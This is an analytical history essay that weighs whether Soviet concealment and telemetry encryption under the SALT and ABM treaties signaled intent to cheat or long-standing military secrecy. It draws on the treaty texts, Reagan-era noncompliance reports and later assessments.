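# Whether Soviet secrecy under arms control treaties signaled intent to cheat or military habit

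## What the treaties said about concealment

During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements to limit their long-range nuclear forces. In each one they promised, with some exceptions, not to hide the weapons covered from the other side's satellites and listening posts. In January 1984 the Reagan administration began sending Congress noncompliance reports, which listed the concealment and encryption of missile-test data among Soviet treaty violations. Administration officials took the hiding as evidence of cheating, or of an intent to cheat (the bad-faith reading). Many arms control analysts replied that the Soviet military hid nearly everything it did, so its secrecy was weak evidence about compliance (the habit reading). Judging between the two readings requires knowing what the two governments had promised, which was much less than general openness.

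### Three agreements

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) began in 1969 and ended on 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred each country from building a missile defence of its whole territory and had no expiry date (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on offensive weapons that banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 and capped launchers aboard submarines (National Academies, *SALT I Interim Agreement*, 1972). Both took effect on 3 October 1972.

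Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the intended replacement for the freeze, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. It also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile and limited throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver towards its target, including warheads, the stage that releases them and decoys. The treaty was to run to the end of 1985.

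SALT II never entered into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its debate because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Each government then said it would observe the terms as long as the other did. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan promised not to undermine the SALT agreements if Moscow held back to the same degree.

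The promise about concealment had different legal force in each agreement, though its wording hardly changed. In the ABM Treaty it was binding law throughout the 1980s. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, although the two sides were still exchanging notices under it in 1979. In SALT II the promise was only a political commitment, which is not legally binding. International law did forbid a signatory to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until that country made clear that it would not join, but this duty was looser than keeping every clause. In 1984 and 1985, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating its political commitment to SALT II.

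### Satellites instead of inspectors

None of the three agreements provided for on-site inspections. Each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning its own monitoring tools, such as satellites and listening posts, operated from outside the other's territory.

Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst and the first American commissioner on the treaties' consultative body, told senators at a closed hearing that the Soviets saw secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. The hearing was later released as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1964 the Soviets had turned down an American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, ostensibly because it required extensive inspection on the ground. Graybeal suspected that they also disliked negotiating while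 they were behind. Around 1966 American planners decided to limit launchers instead of missiles, because satellites can count silos, which are large and fixed, while a missile can be kept in a shed.

So the limits applied to things each side could see. SALT II also limited missiles' throw-weight, which photographs can't show, so some of the evidence had to come from flight tests. During these tests, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground, and the other side can intercept them.

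The treaties never defined national technical means. Krass (1985), in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a book on verification, found this odd because the treaties defined far more trivial things in detail. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive methods, and an incomplete list might have left the unlisted ones unprotected. Americans usually explained Soviet reluctance to define the term by saying that Moscow would not recognise listening posts in third countries as legitimate. The lack of a definition mattered for concealment because a government could deny any duty to leave a monitoring method unobstructed if it did not accept that method as legitimate.

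### The rule, phrase by phrase

All three agreements contain the same two-sentence rule on concealment. The first sentence bars both parties from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", meaning that neither may deliberately hide things in ways that hamper the other's checks on compliance. Under the second, this obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." A separate paragraph forbids interfering with the other side's national technical means, for example by attacking a satellite.

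The 1972 texts did not define "deliberate" concealment. An agreed statement attached to SALT II defined deliberate concealment measures as those a party carries out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, so a measure's purpose determined whether it qualified. A roof may block a satellite's view as well as camouflage netting does, but it is not deliberate concealment if its real purpose is to keep snow off a work crew. Under SALT II, the parties were to discuss questions of such "unintended impeding" in the consultative body. Photographs do not show purpose, so observers have to infer it from the timing, the pattern and whether the innocent explanation holds up.

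The rule covered only concealment that would "impede verification" of compliance with an agreement's provisions. A party could therefore lawfully conceal the accuracy of its missiles, which SALT II did not limit. The texts also set no threshold for how much a measure had to hinder verification before it broke the rule. The State Department's July 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with the hearing, stated that encoding telemetry would be inconsistent with the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification, and that so far it had not.

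However, a single act can hide information both lawfully and unlawfully. Krass points out that the telemetry needed to measure throw-weight, which SALT II limited, also helps in estimating accuracy, which it did not limit. A government that scrambled the signal to protect the accuracy figure would hide the throw-weight figure too. Soviet negotiators held that verification should collect only what a treaty provision required, but with telemetry there was often no clean way to do that.

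The exemption for current practices allowed concealment that was already habitual. If a Soviet shipyard was already fitting out submarines under cover in May 1972, it could continue, even when this hindered American satellites. American negotiators saw the risk. Six days before the signing, they issued a statement, reprinted by the National Academies, stressing the importance of applying the concealment rule to submarines at berth or fitting out. But the statement was unilateral, and Graybeal told the senators that unilateral statements did not bind the Soviets.

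The exemption covered only "current" practices, so new or expanding concealment was open to challenge in a way that old concealment was not. To show that a cover over a building hall broke the rule, an analyst needed to know what the same yard had done before the agreement. SALT II repeated the exemption in 1979, which arguably moved the baseline from 1972 to 1979 and protected some practices that had begun in between.

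Flight-testing is not on the list of exempt activities, and the SALT II understandings made clear that the concealment rule applied to it. They forbade disguising which missile belonged with which launcher during tests. They also banned silo shelters that impeded verification, and allowed encrypted telemetry unless withholding the data impeded verification. They expressly permitted tests of the decoys that a missile releases to fool enemy defences.

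The treaties still allowed a great deal of secrecy. Neither government had to admit visitors, publish its deployments or explain what a building was for. This freedom was worth more to the Soviet Union because American society was more open. Soviet officials had asked whether 177 old American missile launchers were really out of service, and Graybeal remarked that they could have read the county property records or driven to a silo and walked up to it. Americans could not check Soviet missile fields in these ways.

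Graybeal thought it smart to have left "deliberate concealment" loosely defined. A precise list would have revealed to the Soviets which telemetry channels the United States could read and invited them to design around the wording. A loose definition also left Washington free to challenge whatever worried it. This defence is fair as long as the challenge takes place in private, between people who want an answer. In a public quarrel, the loose definition let an accuser call almost any cover a violation and the accused call it routine. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many of the early compliance concerns to vague or ambiguous treaty language.

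### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments could challenge each other privately in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which they set up in December 1972. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and a deputy from each side. According to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the SCC was to consider questions about compliance, "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", and unintended interference with national technical means, and to agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. Each side could also supply information to reassure the other, but only "on a voluntary basis".

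As Podvig and Woolf explain, these treaties created no independent organisation to collect data or settle disputes, and each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission in 1979, told senators that the commission spent most of its time carrying out the agreements, and that each side made roughly as many complaints as the other because the Soviets made sure of it. If he was right, the number of complaints was a poor measure of who was cheating.

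The SCC's regulations required it to meet in private and to publish nothing from its proceedings unless both commissioners consented. Graybeal added that neither commissioner could stop his own government from releasing the results. He still valued the privacy because it let the two sides clear up a puzzling observation before outsiders decided that the agreements were failing. Senator Edmund Muskie warned that the public heard only that every issue had been resolved satisfactorily, and that people would sooner believe a specific charge that had received no specific answer than a general assurance. The State Department published summaries of the complaints in 1978 and 1979, and Soviet officials objected to the first. Americans who argued about Soviet concealment in the 1980s therefore had many published accusations to read, but much less about how Soviet representatives had replied.

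### Seeing and judging

Graybeal also distinguished monitoring from verification, a distinction often lost in the later debate. Intelligence agencies do the monitoring, reporting what they have seen or heard and how sure they are. Verification falls to policy officials, who use those reports to judge compliance and decide what to do next. In the American system, interagency committees studied the intelligence and the president decided whether to raise a matter in the SCC.

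If a satellite photographs a canvas cover over a missile silo, the cover's presence is a monitoring finding that few people would dispute. Verification involves judging whether the cover was meant to block the view, whether it kept the United States from checking a limit, and whether crews had always worked under canvas. Two honest officials could disagree on each question. Podvig and Woolf write that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment and sometimes rest more on politics than on technical evidence. Concealment makes disagreements harder to resolve because it removes observations that would narrow them.

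### Three separate questions

When someone in the 1980s said that Soviet concealment proved bad faith, the claim could mean any of three things.

Whether the concealment was itself a breach depends on whether its purpose was to impede verification, whether it actually did so, and whether the exemption applied. Concealment could be a violation even if the hidden weapon was legal.

The wording of the concealment rule cannot show whether concealment hid another breach, such as an extra launcher or an oversized missile. That takes evidence about the hidden object. A government can unlawfully scramble the telemetry of a missile that stays within every limit, and it can also build too many missiles under a roof that the exemption allows. A breach can also be in plain view, such as a large radar in a forbidden place, which is visible to any satellite that passes over.

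Whether the concealment revealed intent is the hardest question to settle, and the word "deliberate" makes it look easier than it is. An official who finds deliberate concealment has concluded only that its purpose was to block the other side's view. A general may want that because he plans to exceed a limit, or because he does not want the Pentagon to know how accurate his missiles are. The bad-faith reading depends on the first motive. On the habit reading, a particular act can break the concealment rule without pointing to cheating on anything else.

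### Timeline, 1972 to 1991

- May 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which take effect in October.
- December 1972: The two governments establish the SCC. It holds its first session in May 1973.
- October 1977: The Interim Agreement reaches the end of its five-year term.
- June 1979: Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II.
- January 1980: Carter asks the Senate to delay the treaty.
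- May 1982: Reagan says that he will not undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union shows equal restraint.
- 1983: The United States complains in the SCC about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location violated the ABM Treaty.
- January 1984: Reagan sends Congress the first noncompliance report.
- May 1986: Reagan announces that the SALT limits will no longer guide American force decisions.
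- 1987: The two countries sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which adds inspections to national technical means.
- 1991: They sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), months before the Soviet Union collapses.

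## The Reagan administration's case that concealment showed bad faith

In 1982 Ronald Reagan set up a senior group to examine Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. Congress then required him to report on the subject, and he sent the first report on 23 January 1984. The accompanying letter and fact sheet, which the Reagan Library (1984) reproduces, cover seven issues, only one of which was mainly about concealment. Officials found that the Soviet Union was encrypting the telemetry of new missiles in a way that deliberately impeded verification of SALT II, and they called this a violation without qualification.

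That finding did not explain why the Soviets were hiding the data. The administration inferred bad faith from its other charges and from years of unsuccessful complaints. It also believed, though it kept this secret, that a single Soviet office ran the concealment.

### Grades of finding

In January 1984, officials graded their charges against the Soviet Union by how sure they were. They wrote that it had violated the bans on biological and chemical weapons, a requirement to give notice of large military exercises, and the SALT II rule on encryption. They judged that the radar near Krasnoyarsk was "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty. They called the SS-X-25, a missile then in testing, a "probable" violation of SALT II's limit of one new type for each side. The suspected deployment of an older missile, the SS-16, was also a "probable" violation, and Soviet nuclear tests were a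 "likely" violation of a 150-kiloton limit. Officials conceded that the evidence on both missiles and the tests was ambiguous.

A second report followed on 1 February 1985, with a covering letter that the Reagan Library (1985) also reproduces. Five days later Reagan signed a secret directive with fuller findings, National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 161. The directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), covers nineteen issues, seven old and twelve new. Officials judged six to be violations and three more to be probable or likely violations. They cleared the Soviets on two, called the evidence ambiguous on two and insufficient on one, and on another said only that the Soviets "may be preparing" a missile defence of their whole territory. The remaining four concerned launcher totals, the Backfire bomber and a submarine missile, and the declassified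 text omits some or all of those findings.

The third report reached Congress in December 1985. Its secret counterpart, NSDD 202, is in a declassified file that begins with NSDD 135, the White House's *Los Angeles Olympic Games Counterintelligence and Security Precautions* (1984). The published version listed nine violations. According to Gertz's *Washington Times* article *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (1986), the secret version listed a tenth.

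| Issue | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-25 as a second new missile type | Probable violation | Violation | Violation |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Violation | Violation |
| SS-16 deployment | Probable violation | Probable violation | Equipment probably being removed |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Likely violation | Likely violation |
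| Testing air-defence and ABM parts together | Not covered | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Mobile ABM parts | Not covered | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Reuse of old SS-7 missile sites | Not covered | In compliance | Violation |
| Conversion of old missile submarines | Not covered | In compliance | Not covered |
| Hiding which launcher served the SS-25 | Not covered | Not covered | Violation |

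The two findings of no violation in February 1985 support the administration's case, since a list meant only to condemn would probably have left them out. The administration later changed one of these findings because, by December, Soviet crews were using buildings at two former SS-7 sites to support the SS-25. Officials had earlier warned that construction at the former SS-7 sites might become a breach.

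Other findings went beyond their evidence. Officials judged the evidence on joint testing of air-defence and ABM components insufficient for a full assessment, yet concluded in the same entry that the Soviets had probably broken the rule. All six ABM findings in NSDD 202 end with the suspicion of a territorial missile defence, including two that officials called ambiguous. Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent and each is hard to explain innocently. NSDD 202 does not argue that these signs met those conditions.

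### The argument in five premises

No official set out the inference from concealment to bad faith in one place. Assembled from the documents, it runs like this:

1. The Soviets knew which data the United States needed for verification.
2. They withheld those data.
3. They kept withholding them after the United States complained.
4. They withheld them on the very programmes whose legality was in doubt.
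5. A central authority directed the hiding.

The conclusion is that Soviet leaders hid the data in order to cheat, or at least to keep the option open.

Officials assumed that the Soviets knew what they were withholding, but did not argue the point in public. The assumption was reasonable up to a point, because Moscow had accepted a text that banned encryption wherever it impeded verification, and American diplomats had since told Soviet diplomats that it did. But the Soviets could know that Washington objected without knowing which measurements it lacked. The more carefully American officials hid which telemetry channels they could read, the less they could insist that the Soviets knew exactly what they were withholding.

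The administration did argue that the Soviets were withholding data, but it gave few particulars. In 1984 and 1985 it told the public that the "nature and extent" of the encryption made it a violation, but kept the supporting detail in classified annexes. By February 1987, in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), Reagan was describing the encryption as almost total. In 1985 the administration did not yet have a general study of Soviet secrecy. NSDD 161 names a twentieth issue, the denial of data needed for monitoring, and orders a committee to work on it urgently. Ten months later, in NSDD 202, the White House gave the same committee the same assignment again. So the government had twice accused the Soviets of deliberately impeding verification before it finished its own analysis of how and why they denied data.

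Persistence after complaints is the best documented of the five. American officials had raised all seven of the original issues in the SCC or through diplomatic protests, and they reported in January 1984 that the Soviets had neither met the concerns nor stopped. Reagan raised the subject with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. The Soviets maintained throughout that they were in complete compliance. But there was movement on other matters. In June 1985 the two governments signed an understanding about the joint testing of air-defence and ABM parts, and during that year the Soviets seemed to be clearing SS-16 equipment from their base at Plesetsk. If complaints sometimes worked, the Soviets did not simply disdain treaties. But their willingness to give way on some issues makes their refusal to do so on telemetry look deliberate.

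The link between concealment and suspected violations rested mainly on the SS-25. American officials thought it was a second new type of missile, which SALT II forbade. The Soviets called it a permitted update of an older missile, the SS-13. The Americans replied that it would be illegal even as an update, because SALT II required a single warhead on an existing type to make up at least half the throw-weight, and in the one test for which they had data it did not. The Soviets encrypted the missile's test data, which bore directly on whether it was legal, and according to NSDD 202 they also concealed which launcher it used.

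This is a good argument about one missile, but it is weaker when combined with the charge that encryption was almost total. If the Soviets encrypted nearly everything, they encrypted the tests of lawful missiles too, so encryption doesn't set the SS-25 apart. The extent of the encryption strengthened the case that the Soviets had broken the concealment rule, but it made it harder to infer that any particular missile was illegal. The administration made both arguments and never acknowledged the tension between them.

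### The maskirovka directive

The claim that Soviet concealment was centrally directed is the only premise the administration kept out of its public case. It comes from NSDD 108, a top-secret directive of 12 October 1983 on Soviet camouflage, concealment and deception. Reagan did not mention a Soviet deception office in the fact sheet of January 1984 or the letter of February 1985, and there is no reference to one in the unclassified paragraphs of NSDD 260.

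According to that directive, the Soviets had a doctrine of maskirovka, or measures to mislead an enemy about their capabilities, actions and intentions. They had created a directorate for strategic maskirovka, and many parts of the Soviet government carried out its instructions. They also ran a programme to defeat Western signals interception and overhead photography. Recent discoveries by American analysts, some made by combing through years of old intelligence, suggested that these efforts had worked better than anyone had suspected. Reagan ordered the intelligence agencies to create a central unit of at least ten people to study them.

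The directive is much more cautious on arms control. It states only that the Soviets "may be attempting to deceive the West" about the purpose of basic policies, and gives arms control as the example. It does not claim that the directorate ordered the encryption of telemetry or that the directorate existed to cover treaty violations. Reagan asked for an assessment of the purpose of Soviet deception, due by February 1984, so he did not yet have one that satisfied him when he signed the directive.

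One sentence in NSDD 108 even supports the habit reading. It states that a plan for maskirovka was an integral part of developing and deploying strategic and tactical weapons. Taken literally, this means that lawful weapons came with concealment plans as well as unlawful ones. If a central office hides everything on principle, an observer can learn little from the concealment about which programmes break a treaty. The fifth premise therefore supports bad faith only if the centre chose what to hide with the treaties in mind.

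### From a breach to a pattern

The administration's public conclusion was milder than its premises might suggest. Reagan told Congress in 1984 that noncompliance increased doubts about the Soviet Union "as a negotiating partner". In the fact sheet, officials added that known violations did indirect harm by raising suspicion of undetected ones. Concealment mattered most here, because the United States couldn't see everything and so each of the seven violations became a reason to worry about what it couldn't see.

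By December 1985 the administration was calling the Soviet violations a "pattern". NSDD 202 admitted that some individual violations had little military significance. It argued that they could still become precedents for worse ones, and that in one sense all deliberate violations were equally important, because each called into question the Soviet commitment to arms control. A pattern of breaches is fair evidence of a government's attitude to its promises, but it is poorer evidence about concealment, since several of the listed violations had not depended on hiding. For instance, the Soviets had let radioactive debris from underground tests drift across their borders, and the Krasnoyarsk radar stood in plain view.

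### The advisory study

The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens who advised the president, made the boldest version of the case in a classified study, *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments*. The committee finished the study in late 1983, and Reagan held on to it for ten months. In May 1984 Representative Courter of New Jersey proposed a law to force its release. In the debate, which is in the Reagan Library's *Arms Control and Disarmament, General Advisory Committee on*, Representative Dicks of Washington asked whether the aim was to undercut existing agreements. Courter said it was not, and that the study would probably show Soviet compliance with some of them.

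Reagan sent Congress an unclassified summary of the panel's study on 10 October 1984 without endorsing it. He wrote in the accompanying letter that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the method or the conclusions (Reagan Library, 1984). The panel had found "material breaches" of half of the 26 agreements it examined, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported seventeen such breaches and ten suspected ones. A White House official told the magazine that endorsing the study would have killed arms control, because it would have been hard to explain why the United States was still negotiating.

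In the few declassified pages of the Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, the panel argued that the Soviets had often refused to clear themselves when on-site inspection or an end to test encryption might have resolved a doubt. The argument has intuitive force, since someone wrongly accused usually wants to produce the evidence. But Moscow had been refusing inspectors since before there were any SALT limits to break, so one would have expected it to refuse in the 1980s whether or not it was cheating.

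The panel also found it disturbing that violations had increased markedly since 1972. However, most of the agreements in question date from 1972 or later, so the Soviets had many more obligations they could violate. To show a worsening attitude, the panel would have needed to compare breaches with the number of obligations in force, and the released pages contain no such comparison. The panel was also sometimes more lenient than the administration. It concluded that Soviet use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan had not breached explicit commitments under the Geneva Protocol, because Moscow had reserved the right not to be bound towards countries outside it.

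The fullest account of Soviet motive is secondhand, from a newsletter's summary of the panel's briefing. Eder (1984), in *Soviet arms control violations*, reposted the article from the trade newsletter *Military Space*, whose staff had obtained a copy of the briefing. The briefing reportedly stated that the Soviets signed treaties they were already planning to violate, and that their concealment was centrally managed and had grown throughout the SALT process. The newsletter also described a deception department in the Soviet defence ministry under General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior military member of the Soviet delegation to SALT I. If that is right, one of the men who negotiated the concealment rule was also in charge of concealment, which is the closest anyone came to tying the fifth premise to the treaties.

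The briefing contained one piece of evidence that bore on intent. Soviet crews at the suspected SS-16 site reportedly moved equipment under roofs when American surveillance was near, leaving tracks in the snow that revealed what they had done. This timing is good evidence that the crews wanted to avoid being photographed. Officials still called it ambiguous whether they were also protecting an illegal deployment.

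### Senators and think tanks

The panel and its loudest supporters in the Senate were not independent of each other, and their agreement may have reflected the work of one analyst, David Sullivan. *Time* reported that the panel's study drew heavily on data that Sullivan had gathered and interpreted. Sullivan, formerly of the CIA, had lost his job at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in March 1981 after trying to get the administration to endorse a long list of alleged violations. He then advised three Republican senators, James McClure, Steven Symms and Jesse Helms, who engineered the study's release.

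These critics thought the first noncompliance report was too mild. Nine days after it appeared, McClure (1984) told the Senate in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* that treaty violations were nothing new. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, called the report "illustrative only". Outside experts, by contrast, objected that the evidence was inconclusive on all seven counts.

Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming argued that the legal debate over Soviet compliance missed the point, in an article that William Clark, the national security adviser, sent to Reagan in October 1983. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) contains the article and Clark's note. Wallop was replying in part to Senator Joseph Biden, who had said that the encryption of nearly all telemetry from new missiles raised questions about Soviet compliance. "These activities are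 not questions; they are answers!" he wrote. Wallop argued that questions about a dictatorship's compliance were really about its intentions, and that democracies avoided them because the answers would force a burdensome change of policy.

Wallop also noticed a reason to suspect bad faith even without a proven violation. SALT II defined a new missile by small differences in size and weight, so a government could build much better missiles within the limits, or slightly outside them, and encryption would make it hard for others to tell which. Concealment would therefore help a state that meant to operate at the edge of the rules. This argument is plausible, but it describes a state that avoids open breaches when it can, not one that signs treaties in order to break them. Wallop's confidence about Soviet intentions came from his view of dictatorships rather than from the telemetry, so he would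 have read almost any secrecy in the same way.

Another argument was that even unencrypted data might be false. The essay *Disinformation* described how analysts who re-examined old missile transmissions came to believe that the Soviets had doctored them to mislead American intelligence. By this reasoning, nothing the Soviets did with their telemetry could have counted as reassurance, because withheld data suggested cheating and freely available data might be meant to deceive.

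Heritage Foundation papers had discussed SALT violations since the 1970s, and by 1987 they treated secrecy, maskirovka and the violations as a single case. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), which Derek Leebaert prepared for the foundation, quoted a CIA memorandum of June 1986 on Soviet data denial. According to the memorandum, Soviet concealment had become "more extensive and disturbing" since SALT I, which made noncompliance considerably harder to detect. The increase matters more than a constant high level would, because the treaties exempted only current practices and habit alone does not explain growth. The paper also reports that the Soviets kept 98 percent of their land closed to foreigners, which points toward habit, because nearly all of that land must have held nothing that a treaty limited.

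### Ford's later defence

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, reviewed the whole series of compliance reports a generation later in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020). In his reading, Moscow's conduct followed the state of its relations with Washington. Moscow cheated when rivalry was intense and it saw an advantage, became more compliant and more open as the Cold War ended, and slid back under Vladimir Putin. This claim is more careful than the advisory panel's because it treats bad faith as something a government can adopt or abandon, and that American pressure can affect. Ford quoted the 1990 report, in which officials credited their own "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" for a change in Soviet behaviour.

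He also conceded that one charge had been wrong. The administration had listed oversized Soviet nuclear tests as a "likely" violation in every report from 1984 to 1987, but joint experiments with the Soviets, starting in 1987, showed that there had been no cheating.

Ford measured Soviet behaviour by American accusations, which weakens his history. Accusations could rise in tense years because the Soviets cheated more or because officials in Washington were readier to accuse them, and readers cannot tell which from the reports alone. His argument is stronger where it rests on conduct that anyone could see, such as the Soviets' new willingness to admit inspectors in the late 1980s. It is also hard to reconcile with his own finding that Russia kept to its strategic arms treaties for decades, including years when it was breaking other agreements and relations were poor.

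### The end of SALT observance

Reagan had filled many posts with directors of the Committee on the Present Danger, as *Arms Control Discourse* notes, and that group had campaigned against SALT II. In late 1984 *Time* reported that some hard-liners hoped a tough compliance report would prepare the way for abandoning the SALT limits. Some of the people pressing for a stern verdict therefore had a policy reason to want one, though that does not make the findings false.

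Reagan moved more slowly, and on 10 June 1985 he gave the Soviets extra time. He said he would judge them on whether they corrected their noncompliance, reversed their military build-up and negotiated seriously on arms reductions. The December report showed no correction. On 27 May 1986 he announced that American force decisions would from then on depend on the threat from Soviet forces and not on the SALT standards. In NSDD 260 he called the continuing pattern of noncompliance the "primary reason" for that decision, though he had found that the Soviets had fallen short on the other two tests as well. Both agreements were past their end dates by then.

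The SCC held a special session in July at Moscow's request. The Americans promised not to deploy more strategic launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union had, as long as the threat did not change significantly. On 28 November 1986 the United States exceeded the SALT II limit by putting into service its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

Supporters of the limits thought this was a bad trade. The Soviets had stayed within at least one SALT II limit. In late 1984 they had 818 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, two below the permitted 820, which suggests that they were tracking the limit. *Time* cited an estimate by the Congressional Research Service that the Soviets would have about 14,000 strategic weapons by 1994 with SALT in force and could have about 30,000 without it. The administration replied that it would not accept a double standard in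 which only one side kept the rules. NSDD 202, however, accused the Soviets of exceeding the total number of launchers and bombers they had when they signed, so the dispute was partly about which limits mattered.

The decision also changed how Reagan used the encryption charge. His next report to Congress, sent on 10 March 1987, no longer included the SALT findings in its body (Reagan Library 1987). In NSDD 260, the report's secret counterpart, he explained that the United States had put both agreements behind it. The report's introduction still mentioned encryption and concealment, which Reagan cited as obstacles to monitoring Soviet programmes and as a reason to insist that any new treaty be effectively verifiable.

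## The case that Soviet secrecy was routine

Most analysts who rejected the bad-faith reading agreed with the administration that the Soviets were encrypting telemetry and keeping foreigners away from their bases and factories, but they disputed its explanation. Soviet officers had been hiding weapons from foreigners and from the Soviet public since long before SALT, and they kept secrets even from their own diplomats. The Soviet government would therefore have looked secretive even if it had kept every promise.

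### How much harm the secrecy did

People who held this view disagreed about whether the secrecy mattered. Soviet officials maintained that it did no harm. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of Krass's 1985 book, reprints seven Soviet principles for checking treaties. One was that verification must not infringe a state's sovereign rights, and another was that modern science made it impossible to hide a serious violation for long. If that were true, secrecy would not protect a cheat or harm the other side.

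Some Americans came close to this position. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, testified on SALT II that the Soviets faced a "double bind", because they could hide only cheating too small to matter, and anything larger would be detected in time for a response. In *Technology and politics*, Krass considered an American scenario in which the Soviets hide 500 multiple-warhead missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long, in ordinary-looking buildings across the country. The Soviets would have to assemble the missiles on the spot, supply warheads and crews, and keep everyone quiet, all to prepare a surprise attack whose outcome nobody could predict. Krass thought that no responsible leader would take that risk.

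That argument is persuasive about large numbers of missiles. It is weaker for limits on what a missile can do, such as throw-weight, because a government can exceed those limits without building more missiles.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich called excessive encryption troubling and thought it was relevant to Soviet credibility. They judged that the United States was probably justified in claiming a breach of the concealment rule, but they did not accept that this proved cheating on the missiles themselves. They wrote that the Soviets might be hiding a throw-weight that SALT II forbade, but might also be hiding how accurately the new missiles could hit American ones. Pike and Rich expected Moscow to exploit loopholes and to do "a certain amount of chiseling on the spirit of the treaties".

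Michael Krepon, a compliance expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Time that the Soviets usually exploited ambiguities in treaties and that critics of arms control immediately called this a violation. *SALT Shakers*, an article in the CIA's archive, described Moscow as probing grey areas and giving justifications that each had a grain of plausibility. *Great strategic debate*, a *Foreign Policy* article from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concluded from three agreements that cheating had brought no significant advantage. It also warned that deep distrust was making arms control less useful.

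These writers agreed with the administration more than the public quarrel suggested. Pike and Rich more or less accepted the encryption charge, but they disagreed with Reagan about what it implied and whether to make it in public.

### Where the secrecy came from

Late in the SALT II talks, Soviet negotiators gave the Americans official figures on Soviet launchers and heavy bombers. According to SIPRI, Vladimir Semyonov, the head of the Soviet delegation, said this had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

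Tsypkin's (1990) study for the Pentagon, *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, described the secrecy as much more recent. Russia had opened itself to Europe, to varying degrees, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because its economy needed the contact. In the 1920s Soviet military publications discussed tactics and technology fairly frankly. German engineers designed guns for the Red Army, and German officers worked with it in nearly every field until Hitler came to power. In 1936 the Soviets let Western observers watch a major exercise in the Kiev military district, including paratroop landings, because they wanted Britain and France as allies against Germany.

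The extreme secrecy that American analysts knew dated from the late 1930s and the 1940s. During Stalin's purge of the Red Army, the authorities accused tens of thousands of officers of spying for foreign powers. Later generations of officers remembered this and refused to disclose anything in order to protect themselves. Even official contact with wartime allies could bring an officer under suspicion. Tsypkin cites a naval officer in Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* who is in a labour camp because his superiors once assigned him to work with the Royal Navy.

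Soviet commanders also came to value secrecy because the war convinced them that deception won campaigns. Their favorite example was the 1945 attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria, for which they used a deception plan to hide the movement of large forces from the west of the country to the east. After the victory, Stalin wanted to hide the country's weakness from the outside world and to counteract what millions of Soviet soldiers had seen of capitalism in Central Europe.

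Governments can have reason to hide weaknesses as well as advantages. Tsypkin thought that the Soviet armed forces, long used to being behind in technology, were still hiding their material and human shortcomings in 1990. An American who saw a shrouded missile could not tell whether the Soviets were hiding an illegal capability or poor performance.

Fear of surprise attack also gave the Soviet Union reason to hide its military targets. Germany had nearly defeated it in 1941 by striking without warning, and nuclear weapons made the opening phase of a war look decisive. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's territory from the air. According to SIPRI, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were, which the flights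 would have supplied. The Soviets refused, years before any treaty limited their missiles, so they had reasons for secrecy other than cheating.

The secrecy long outlasted Stalin. Under Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, new laws forbade Soviet citizens to host foreigners overnight or share even unclassified professional information with them. As late as 1989, a general in charge of military mapping defended keeping some eighteenth-century maps secret.

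Bureaucrats had more selfish reasons for liking secrecy. Tsypkin wrote that "no bureaucracy likes the daylight," especially if it has something to hide. Soviet secrecy hid mismanagement, favouritism in promotions and the gap in living standards between the high command and most other officers.

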